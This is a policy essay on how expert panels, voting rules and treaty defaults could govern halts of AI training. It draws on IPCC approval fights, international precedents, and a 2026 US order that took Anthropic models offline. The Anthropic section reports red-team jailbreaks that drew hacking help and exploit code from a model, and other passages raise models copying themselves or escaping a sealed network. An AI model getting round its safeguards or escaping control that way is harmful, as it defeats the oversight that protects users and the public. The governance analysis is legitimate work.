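Governments also check the IPCC's text. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), they only "accept" the long reports, which means agreeing that a report is comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. But they must "approve" each line of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials read. The scientists who wrote the report attend the approval session and check that the summary still matches the chapters, and they may have to change a chapter to match the approved summary.

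The IPCC (2010) has defended this approval as an important check on all the earlier stages. Approval also gives the text political weight, because a government will find it awkward to dispute a sentence in negotiations after agreeing to it.

Approval worked both well and badly in April 2014, when representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to settle the summary of a report on reducing emissions. The fullest account is Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). In one dispute, the draft attributed 80% of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted the sentence to cover the years since 1970 and omit the words "fossil fuels". Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, warned that suppressing facts would be a dereliction of its responsibility. The final sentence kept the finding and added some detail. It attributed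 about 78% of the growth since 1970 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and added that the share was similar between 2000 and 2010.

Another dispute was about how to group countries. The authors had sorted them into four income groups and charted each group's emissions. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off while those from upper-middle-income countries were growing rapidly. The authors defended the groups by arguing that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed.

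Opponents argued that grouping countries by their income at one point in time would bias the results, and Saudi Arabia said in a statement printed in Third World Resurgence that this could compromise the study's scientific integrity. They also said the issue was highly political, because negotiators would draw on the summary in talks about a new climate agreement. The authors assured them that the groups were only a way of presenting the data and had no meaning outside the IPCC, and offered to remove the word "income" from everything but a footnote about method.

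After three days without agreement, governments deleted the income charts, a chart by region, the accompanying paragraphs and references to the chapters where readers could have found the data. Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* quotes the philosopher John Broome, one of the report's authors, as saying that other countries strongly opposed the deletion but could not prevent it because everything in the summary needed consensus.

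Under the IPCC's principles, if consensus fails on a report, governments should explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded. So the summary could in theory have kept the charts and noted who objected. According to *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014), twelve developing countries did record reservations about the long report.

The authors disagreed about how much damage the deletions did. Robert Stavins of Harvard complained that governments had insisted on changes for purely political reasons. David Victor of the University of California objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust, though he stressed that the full report still contained the deleted material. Three other authors, including Navroz Dubash, wanted to keep government approval because it sets IPCC reports apart from many other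 technical reports.

This kind of approval would be much more dangerous for a halt trigger. The deletions in Berlin changed no country's legal obligations, and anyone could still look up the data. But if a treaty halted training only after governments approved a sentence stating that a model met the trigger, a government could prevent the halt by refusing to approve it.

### The same rule for AI

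The UN applied the IPCC's rule to AI but left out line-by-line approval. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which is to produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" summary report a year. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

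The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. The UN Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The panel's two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, meet governments up to twice a year to hear their views, but the resolution has no provision for governments to approve the report.

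Governments could have had much more control over the panel's text. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a council of 40 states that could change the experts' wording by a two-thirds vote, with any single state able to add a footnote recording its disagreement. Under that rule, the objectors in Berlin would have needed two-thirds of the votes to delete the charts. The General Assembly instead let governments decide who sits on the panel and left the text to its members. That makes it easier for the panel to publish unwelcome findings, but also easier for governments to ignore them, since governments never agreed to the wording.

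The panel published a preliminary first report on 1 July 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, the panel said policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well but can't get it as fast as the technology changes. It also said existing safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, said science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

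Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned with the support of 28 countries and the European Union after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It too summarises the evidence without recommending policies. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on the first, interim edition and record dissent, but Bengio had full editorial control. Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". A report can avoid recommendations and still alarm its readers through what it covers, and this one covered only risks.

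The rule applies to the reports, not to the people who write them. Bengio signed both the 2023 call for a pause and the scientists' letter of October 2026. The rule lets him hold such opinions as long as he keeps them out of the reports. But someone who already distrusts those opinions may not be convinced that the reports leave them out.

### Why critics doubt that the line can hold

Sociologists have long doubted that anyone can find a fixed line between science and policy. Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the ways people separate science from everything else, often to protect their own authority. Mahony points out that both scientists and officials do boundary work in the IPCC. The American and German reviewers of the burning embers chapter drew the line in different places, and neither could appeal to an agreed definition.

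In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff found that the scientific committees advising American regulators supply facts and also help decide what science is good enough to support a regulation. In her view, advice works best when regulators and scientists can negotiate the boundary between science and policy instead of treating it as given. Such negotiation is sensible for a regulator that meets its advisers every few months, but it would be risky for a halt panel in the week of a ruling, because a company with a billion dollars at stake would want to take part.

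In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. worried about "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists promote a policy while claiming only to describe the facts. A rule against recommendations could make this worse, since a panellist who wants a halt but may not recommend one can still present the results in the most frightening way. Pielke preferred that experts who engage with policy act as honest brokers, who widen the range of options and explain what each involves.

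Experts can also influence policy through the options they describe. Many of the scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 assessment limited warming by relying on a technique in which power stations burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide. The technique was largely unproven, and the IPCC did not say that countries should use it, but Mahony describes how it later appeared in national plans. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen concluded that the IPCC had narrowed the choices as well as describing them, by treating a few routes as the realistic ones. An AI panel could do the same. If it only compared a six-month halt with tighter computer security, officials might never consider limiting the supply of chips.

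In 2017, the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown challenged the IPCC's claim to neutrality. Mahony cites them when he describes the IPCC's message that something needs to be done and that governments have a range of options. The first half of that message is itself a mild recommendation. Havstad and Brown also rely on the argument from inductive risk.

These critics show that people move the line between science and policy for their own reasons, but not that every statement is equally political. Whether a model copied itself to another computer during a test, for example, does not depend on where an American or German official would draw that line.

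### Mapping the options

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group behind the 2014 report, proposed a way to fix the rule with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. He compares scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Scientists address political questions by working out several routes to different goals, including the side effects of each, and stating the values that each route assumes. Politicians and the public then choose, and may change their minds about a goal when they see what reaching it would involve.

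For a model that has just met a cybersecurity trigger, such a map might compare continuing in a sealed network, continuing without tools, stopping for a month to test new safeguards, and stopping until other countries agree to stop too. The panel could estimate how likely the model would be to escape under each option, how long the work would be delayed and how far rivals might get in the meantime, but it would not say which option was best.

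Havstad and Brown think this repair asks too much. Scientists make so many small choices while producing a map that they can't hand all of them to politicians, and may not notice some of them. A halt panel might also have only days to decide, while an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. Drawing up the options before a training run starts would help, though the panel would still have to fill in the estimates once it saw the model's results.

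Edenhofer doesn't claim that maps are free of values. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he said that the real challenge was how facts and values become entangled, and that his group was attacked in Berlin for trying to be explicit about its assumptions. Stating values openly may therefore be more honest but still draw criticism.

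Defenders of the rule mostly argue that it protects trust. Pouget and colleagues think an AI assessment should avoid prescribing actions in order to keep its scientific credibility and stay out of global politics. A government is more likely to listen to a panel about a model's capabilities if it doesn't expect the panel to tell it how to respond. This matters most between rivals, since Beijing has little reason to believe a body that seems to exist to stop Chinese training runs. A panel that recommended a halt would also be suspected of interpreting the tests to suit its recommendation.

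The IPCC's record gives this argument some support. Mahony doubts that anyone can fix the boundary for good, but credits the IPCC with keeping it stable enough that people still treat its reports as a scientific gold standard. But the IPCC also has thousands of reviewers, open drafts and government approval, so it is hard to tell how much of the trust comes from the rule. Still, the rule makes reports more informative, because authors who can't write "governments should" have to write "if governments want this, they will need that".

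### When a finding stops a training run

The rule assumes that someone reads the finding and then decides what to do. Suppose instead that a treaty requires a halt whenever the panel finds that a model can break into well-defended networks without help. The panel reports that the model broke into eight of the ten networks in the test. That finding contains no advice, but training has to stop immediately. Judged by what happens if politicians do nothing, the panel has moved from the lowest of the four levels of authority to one of the top two.

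Drafters could drop the rule and let the panel openly recommend or order halts. The panel would then have to state its values, so people could argue about them. But it would lose whatever trust the rule had earned it, and it would need a mandate that scientists appointed to summarise research do not have.

Another response is to remove the automatic link between the panel's finding and a halt, and let a minister or council decide. This is the safest way to keep the panel neutral, but it makes the panel an adviser again. It would not remove political pressure either. The summary in Berlin had no automatic effect, but governments fought over it for a week because they expected negotiators to use it later. A panel whose findings ministers nearly always followed would come under almost as much pressure as one that ordered halts itself.

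The most interesting response is to keep the link and argue that the prescription lies in the treaty. A finding about what a model can do does not logically imply that anyone should stop training it. That conclusion also requires the premise that models with that ability must not be trained, which governments supplied when they signed the treaty. The effect of a panel's finding therefore depends on the treaty. Bengio's statement that science could not guarantee safety stopped nobody's training in July, because no treaty attached any consequence to it. The same conclusion from a panel would have stopped every run covered by a treaty that allowed training only if scientists could vouch for a model's safety, but none under a treaty that required proof of danger.

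Medical checks for pilots rest on the same reasoning. A doctor measures and reports a pilot's blood pressure, and aviation rules ground anyone above the limit. It seems fair to say that the rules, rather than the doctor, ground the pilot.

But the doctor knows the limit too. Suppose it is 160, and each of a pilot's readings is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the doctor takes one reading, the pilot has a 50% chance of being grounded. If she kindly takes a second reading whenever the first is too high, and grounds the pilot only if both are, the chance falls to 25%. The rules have not changed, and she has reported every number accurately and given no advice, but her second readings have halved the number of borderline pilots who are grounded.

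A panel's choice of test method can affect whether a training run is halted. Suppose a model has an even chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. A panel that makes one attempt will find the capability half the time, while one that makes up to five will find it about 97% of the time. Either method is defensible. One success shows that the model can do it, which favours more attempts, but a single success in a long series might be a lucky guess that an attacker couldn't rely on. If the treaty doesn't specify the number of attempts, the panel chooses it, knowing which choice is more likely to stop the run.

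The panel also can't solve this by ignoring the consequences. How much evidence it should demand depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, so a panel that ignored the halt would be setting its standard of evidence arbitrarily. If it takes the halt into account, it is making part of the decision about whether to halt. The claim that the prescription lies in the treaty is therefore only as convincing as the treaty is detailed. It holds when inspectors count the computing operations in a run, and nearly holds when the treaty specifies the test, the number of attempts and the treatment of doubtful results. It fails when the treaty requires the panel to judge whether a model is "dangerous", because governments have then delegated the judgment that the IPCC returned to them.

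Drafters can narrow the gap by making the panel publish its methods before it sees any results. The panel would still know which methods tend to produce halts, but it couldn't choose one to save or stop a particular model. Drafters should also expect outsiders to doubt what the panel says about its own work. The authors in Berlin sincerely said that their income groups had no meaning beyond the report, but the governments that expected the groups to cost them money did not believe it.

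The UN panel is poorly suited to halting AI training. It summarises existing research, mostly once a year, and its mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly could change that when it reviews the panel's terms in its session beginning in September 2027, but the change would put the panel's present work at risk. Governments now leave the wording of its reports to the scientists, and they would have much less reason to do so if a sentence could stop a training run. A treaty with automatic triggers would do better to create a separate body that openly makes rulings, so that governments have no need to censor the UN panel's reports.

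## Voting rules for ratifying or overriding an expert finding

A treaty can give halt rulings to a separate body of scientists and still let governments vote on what the scientists decide. As with the four levels of authority, the most important choice in designing that vote is what happens if politicians do nothing. Treaty drafters can choose among four basic rules:

- Under **affirmative ratification**, a finding has no binding effect until enough members vote for it. If they do nothing, training continues.
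- Under a **reversed vote**, the finding takes effect unless enough members vote against it. If they do nothing, training stops.
- **Reverse consensus** is a reversed vote in which rejection has to be unanimous, so one supporter can save the finding.
- A **provisional halt** starts at once and lapses on a fixed date unless enough members vote to confirm it.

### A council of fifteen

Suppose a council of 15 governments receives a finding that a model has met a halt trigger. Six members want to stop the run and nine want it to continue.

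| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 6 for a halt and 9 against | Result if nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification by two-thirds | 10 for | Training continues | Training continues |
| Ratification by simple majority | 8 for | Training continues | Training continues |
| Reversed simple majority | 8 against | Training continues | Training stops |
| Reversed two-thirds | 10 against | Training stops | Training stops |
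| Reverse consensus | 15 against | Training stops | Training stops |
| Provisional halt, confirmed by two-thirds | 10 for | Training stops, then resumes when the period ends | Training stops, then resumes when the period ends |

If ratifying a halt takes a two-thirds vote, any six of the fifteen governments can block a halt that the other nine want. If the vote is reversed, so that a halt stands unless two-thirds vote to overturn it, any six can keep a halt that the other nine oppose. Under a simple majority, the two procedures give the same result when every member votes, so reversing the vote matters only when some members are absent or abstain.

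Abstentions can also decide the outcome under a two-thirds rule. Suppose three members support the halt, seven oppose it and five abstain. If rejection takes two-thirds of all members, the seven are three votes short and the halt stands. If it takes two-thirds of those present and voting, seven out of ten is enough and the halt ends. Under the second rule, a government that abstained to stay neutral could help end the halt without realizing it.

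### Which mistakes each rule makes likely

Suppose each of the 15 governments has a 60% chance of supporting a halt when the panel is right about a danger and a 30% chance when the panel is wrong. If the governments decide independently, the voting rules produce very different mistakes.

| Rule | Panel right, but training continues | Panel wrong, but training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification by two-thirds | 60% | 0.4% |
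| Simple majority | 21% | 5% |
| Reversed two-thirds | 3% | 28% |
| Reverse consensus | Almost never | Over 99% |

The best rule depends on how bad it is to miss a danger relative to halting needlessly, a ratio that also determines how sure a panel should be. If the panel's findings are as likely to be right as wrong, requiring two-thirds to ratify a finding is best only when the ratio is below about 1/8. A simple majority is best from there to about 1.3, and requiring two-thirds to override is best from 1.3 to about 21. Above that, reverse consensus is best, which in practice lets nearly every finding stand.

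These figures depend on the assumed voting habits, but how the rules rank doesn't. Anyone who thinks a missed danger is at least several times worse than a needless halt has a reason to prefer a reversed vote. That reason is weaker for long halts, because a needless long halt does more harm. A treaty could therefore use a reversed vote for a halt of a few weeks and require ratification for a year-long halt.

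Governments also don't vote independently. Suppose five of the 15 are allies of the country where the company is based and always vote against a halt. Two-thirds ratification then needs all ten of the others, which happens only 0.6% of the time even when the panel is right. Under a reversed two-thirds vote, six of the ten are enough to keep the halt in place, so a justified halt survives about 63% of the time and a needless one about 5%. Protection against a blocking minority is the best argument for reversal, and it is a version of the commitment argument for letting experts rule.

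If a halt stands unless governments vote to reject it, both sides can avoid responsibility. A minister can stay silent and blame the scientists, while the scientists can say that governments were free to reject the halt. A treaty can reduce this problem by requiring a recorded vote within a fixed number of days. The halt would still stand if too few governments voted to reject it.

A provisional halt avoids most of these problems for as long as it lasts. Hastings-Woodhouse compares a short halt that any member of the technical staff could start to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. She also considers the risk of sabotage and suggests an alternative in which staff could only request a pause, and a review team would have to consider the request quickly. Opponents of a provisional halt, like opponents of any halt that politicians have to renew, can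 simply wait for it to expire. But if the panel can order a second provisional halt on the same evidence, the time limit has no effect, so the treaty should require new evidence for a repeat.

### Four existing models

Governments already use versions of these rules in trade, seabed mining, environmental protection and public finance.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the purest form of reverse consensus. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members adopted a ruling on a trade dispute only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, members now adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or they decide by consensus not to adopt it. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so the country that won the case can always prevent rejection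 by objecting.

The lone supporter of a halt might be a rival of the country where the run is taking place. In a trade dispute, the winner's wish to see the ruling adopted is harmless because independent panellists have already found in its favour. A halt panel would also have made a finding, but a rival would have reason to support it even if it was doubtful. Automatic adoption can also fail because of how judges are appointed. WTO members appoint the judges of its appeals body by consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until the body could no longer hear cases in December 2019. A losing country can now prevent a ruling's adoption by appealing to a body that can't sit. A halt treaty would need a rule that fills the panel's seats even when a great power refuses to agree on a name.

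The seabed model is closest in form, because the recommendation comes from a commission of technical specialists. The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Its Council must approve a mining plan that the Legal and Technical Commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members present and voting reject it (1994 Agreement on implementing Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention, annex, section 3, paragraph 11). The two-thirds must include a majority in each of the Council's chambers, which group states by their interests, so a single chamber can block a rejection. If the Council does not decide within the prescribed period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

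That default favours mining. If the Commission recommends against a plan, the Council may still approve it under its ordinary rules. When mining threatens serious harm to the marine environment, the Commission can recommend an emergency order to suspend work, but only the Council can issue it. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would make it hard to overrule a panel that approved training but easy to ignore one that warned against it.

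The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without national ratification. Under Article 2(9), the parties consider assessments by expert panels and try to reach consensus. If they can't, they can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries covered by the treaty's special terms and a majority of the other countries. The change normally binds every party six months after notification, and no country can opt out. Adding a new chemical, however, takes an amendment that countries must ratify.

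This is still affirmative voting, so doing nothing leaves the old limits in place. Its advantage for AI is speed, because governments could ratify a treaty with a cybersecurity trigger once, then let their council lower the test score that activates it. A completely new kind of trigger would go back to national legislatures. The arrangement suits setting rules for future halts better than ordering a halt, which might be needed within days.

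In 2011 the European Union adopted a reversed vote for penalties on euro-area countries that break its budget rules. Under Regulation 1173/2011, a deposit or fine that the European Commission recommends is adopted unless a qualified majority of the Council of national ministers rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority usually means 55% of the countries with 65% of the population. The country facing the penalty doesn't vote, which would be a sensible rule for a halt treaty too.

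However, the reversed vote protects a recommendation only once somebody makes it. When Spain and Portugal faced fines in 2016, the Commission itself recommended setting them at zero. A government that can't gather enough votes to defeat a finding will try to prevent it instead, so stronger default rules make it more important to protect the panel from pressure.

Under a reversed vote, a decision by scientists to halt AI training would stand unless politicians rejected it. This would combine the WTO's default with the seabed commission's expertise. None of the four models lets natural scientists stop an activity this way.

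### When two powers hold vetoes

A veto can block a halt or protect one, depending on the default. Suppose the United States and China sit on the council of 15, each with the power to block any decision, and the run under review is American. If the council must ratify a halt, the United States can block it even when the other 14 members want it. If a halt stands unless the council rejects it, the United States cannot veto the halt, but China can veto the rejection and keep the run halted, even if the other 14 members want to lift the halt.

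Neither result is attractive. The first exempts the countries where most frontier training takes place, and the second lets each of them use a halt against the other. Mutual deterrence might prevent this if each feared having its own runs stopped, but a country that had fallen behind would lose little from a long halt on both sides.

The pause order in MIRI's draft, which either founding power can veto, is a third arrangement. Scher and colleagues have in effect chosen a reversed vote in which one vote against is enough to reject the order, whereas under reverse consensus one vote in favour is enough to save it. Having the pause stand by default still matters, since a government that cancels a pause has to do so openly and explain itself to a rival that may respond by cancelling its own. But the veto also covers the technical body's other decisions. Read literally, the draft would let China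 veto a decision to let a paused American run resume.

The draft allows the council to grow, and each new member would have a veto. If each member had an independent 10% chance of vetoing a given pause, 81% of pauses would survive a council of two, 59% a council of five and only 21% a council of 15. Adding members would make the council more representative, but it would make a halt much harder to keep unless the new members gave up the veto.

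The treaty could exclude the country hosting the run from the vote, as the EU does with budget fines, and require votes from at least a few members outside either power's alliances to keep the halt in place. A great power might refuse to sign on those terms, but it might accept them for halts of two or three weeks, because it would lose a little time at most.

### What an override should have to explain

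The best-known European judgment on the authority of scientific advice concerns antibiotics in chicken and pig feed. Farmers had been adding them to make animals grow faster, and in 1998 the EU's Council banned four of them because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, but the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had advised that its use there posed no immediate risk to public health and that the Danish data didn't justify the ban.

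Pfizer sued, partly because the Council had departed from this advice. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims on 11 September 2002 (case T-13/99), according to a summary in a UN Environment Programme legal database. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the committee's job was to give the institutions the facts they needed to decide. The court held that scientific legitimacy "is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority", because the scientists have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities, whereas the Commission is under the European Parliament's political control.

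The court also required a political institution that disregards its experts' opinion to explain why, with reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The institution may act without conclusive proof of a risk and need not wait for more research, but it can't rely on pure conjecture. If it meets these conditions, the judges check only for manifest error and don't choose between competing scientific views.

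The court held the scientists to the same standard. Denmark later submitted a study on live rats, and the committee replied only that it contained nothing new. The court refused to treat that reply as a scientific opinion because the committee had given no reasons and hadn't followed its own procedure. A halt panel that announced its trigger had been met without giving reasons would deserve no more deference than the committee's reply.

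The judgment supports political control of halts less strongly than the quotation suggests. The committee was set up to advise, so the court did not have to decide whether a legislature could give scientists binding power. A panel created by an elected legislature would have more than scientific legitimacy. The politicians in the case were also more cautious than their advisers, while the worry about AI is mainly that politicians would be less cautious. They would have to explain a departure from expert advice in either direction, but the court tolerated uncertainty because of the precautionary principle, which supports protective measures. That principle would give little help to a government that cited uncertainty as a reason to keep training.

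Paskalev (2012) argues that when authorities answer doubts about their legitimacy by basing regulation on science, they end up deferring to obscure scientific bodies that are even less legitimate. A duty to match the experts' scientific quality could have that effect. A small country's ministry may have nobody able to answer a 300-page evaluation, so its minister's safest course would be to agree.

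A council can limit this by separating two grounds for an override. If it thinks the panel misread the tests, it is disputing a fact and should give scientific reasons. If it accepts the finding but thinks the risk is worth taking, it is making the choice that the court left to public authorities, which have broad discretion over how much risk society should accept. Scientific tests cannot settle that question, so the council should have to state the risk it is accepting and defend it in public.

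This distinction is harder to apply to a vote. Of the nine members opposing the halt in the example, four might think the test was faulty, three might accept the risk and two might fear a rival, so no single reason would explain the council's decision. The treaty could require each member to publish its own reason, or it could count votes towards an override only if enough members sign the same written statement of reasons. The second rule would make overrides rarer, because governments that agree on the result often disagree about why.

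### Lifting a halt

The decision to lift a halt depends on different evidence from the decision to impose it. A model that could break into hospital networks in March can still do so in September, but the security around the model, the hospitals' defences, or scientists' ability to predict the model's behaviour may have changed. The panel that tested the model may not be the best judge of all three.

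The vote also needs its own default, and a rule that makes a halt hard to block can combine badly with one that makes it hard to lift. In the council of 15, six supporters can keep a new halt alive under a reversed two-thirds vote. If lifting it also takes two-thirds, the same six can keep it going for years, and a minority will have imposed a moratorium. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would need a supermajority to resume training because the decision may be irreversible, which makes sense for the first weeks. A treaty could require ten votes to lift a halt in its first three months and eight after that. After a year, it could require eight votes to continue the halt.

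Drafters have written much less about ending limits on AI than about imposing them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares eight arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None names a condition that would show its purpose had been achieved and end the agreement. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, lets a member withdraw with notice over "extraordinary events". North Korea used the clause in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

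Finke judges possible exit conditions by four standards, in order of importance: how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they leave to states, whether everyone can verify them, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the time preparing to race when it arrives. A period without AI incidents shows little about more powerful models that nobody has trained yet, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose.

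Approval by a council of experts looks better on accuracy. Finke objects that states would see it as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. They might weigh the dangers differently from the experts, for example by caring more about mass unemployment than about AI systems escaping control. Even if the states agreed with one another, they might accept more or less risk than the council would. This objection is about acceptable risk, so it has less force against a council that answers a narrow technical question.

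But narrow questions can have misleading answers. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. When the public was invited to try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An exit condition based on the first result would have lifted the limits too early.

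Under his own recommendation, the agreement would last five years, during which experts at a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, including preparations for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Governments would decide whether to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The notice would give the others time to react if a country outside the agreement were catching up.

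Under Finke's scheme, the limits expire after five years unless governments agree to extend them, so a government that wants them to expire only has to refuse every proposal until then. This default deserves more attention than he gives it, though he allows a variation in which a chosen group of signatories could decide for everyone. His scheme also assumes a cap on computing power. He suggests that limits tied directly to dangerous capabilities might not need separate conditions for relaxation, because they would apply only to dangerous systems. That is true for models that never trigger the limits, but a model that did would stay halted until somebody judged the safeguards good enough.

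Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They leave the exact test open but suggest several conditions, including an alignment research field with years of success and scientific consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Others are strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. All of these require judgment, and most would take years to meet.

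The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, was signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people. As quoted by Scher and colleagues, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in", so neither scientists nor the public could lift the ban alone.

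Requiring both scientists and the public to agree before a ban ends prevents some mistakes and causes others. Suppose the two groups make mistakes independently. If the ban ought to stay, and there is a 10% chance that scientists wrongly agree to end it and a 20% chance that the public does, it ends wrongly only 2% of the time. If the ban ought to end, and scientists recognise this 90% of the time and the public 80%, it ends only 72% of the time. In practice the public would learn much of what it knows from the scientists, so the two would often be wrong together, and requiring public agreement would protect people less than these numbers suggest.

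Public agreement matters even when the scientists are right, because they can judge whether a system is controllable but not whether people want to live with it. The quoted conditions don't specify who would measure scientific agreement or public support. Finke expects that a survey of AI experts in the United States and China would currently produce contradictory answers and no clear majority, so the scientific condition alone would keep a ban in place for now. Opinion polls could measure public support cheaply, but a majority that had never considered the evidence might change its mind after the first serious incident. A referendum would carry more authority, but voters in many countries would have to understand its question in the same way.

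## What happened when officials overruled or bypassed scientific bodies

A council that overrides a finding should do so publicly and give its reasons. Officials have often done neither, and sometimes they have acted without consulting a scientific body. Seven cases, one of them about AI, show what can happen when officials overrule or bypass scientific bodies. They can't show how often officials do this, because people remember these cases for being unusual. Only European fishing quotas, which ministers set for many stocks every year, allow a rate to be calculated.

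| Case | What the experts thought | What officials did | Compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Many outside experts opposed a ban, and government scientists published nothing | Cut off access | Stricter |
| Greenhouse gases, 2009 and 2026 | The gases endanger people | Accepted the finding, then repealed it | The same, then looser |
| Mpox, 2022 | Nine of 15 opposed declaring an emergency | Declared one | Stricter |
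| Whaling, 1982 | Each stock needs its own limit | Banned all commercial whaling | Stricter |
| EU fishing | Each stock has a maximum safe catch | Usually allowed more | Looser |
| Emergency contraception, 2011 | Safe to sell to any age without a prescription | Kept the age limit | Stricter |
| US Medicare board, 2010–2018 | The board never had members | Abolished it | No advice to compare |

Officials were stricter than the experts in four of the seven cases. The case for a binding panel assumes that politicians will usually want to carry on, so these four are useful counterexamples, although officials could easily be the more lenient side in most cases on a different list.

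### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations, to use in defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

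Several teams of experts had already looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, who announced on the day of release that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. They had drawn harmful answers out of the model within hours, and after two more days they could sometimes take it through several steps of an attack. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had narrower success, getting Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

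Other experts thought Amazon's result was unremarkable. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. However, Moussouris had read the report because Anthropic gave it to her, and most of the signatories probably hadn't seen it.

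The public doesn't know what the government's own scientists thought before the order. The Commerce Department has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the release. But earlier that month officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

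Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order after a day of phone calls. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, a source at Anthropic said, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't explain. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

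Officials already distrusted Anthropic for other reasons. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, and one new user was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked whether his own bureau had analysed the models. He added that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off on such a letter.

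Lutnick relied on export law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in his letter, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

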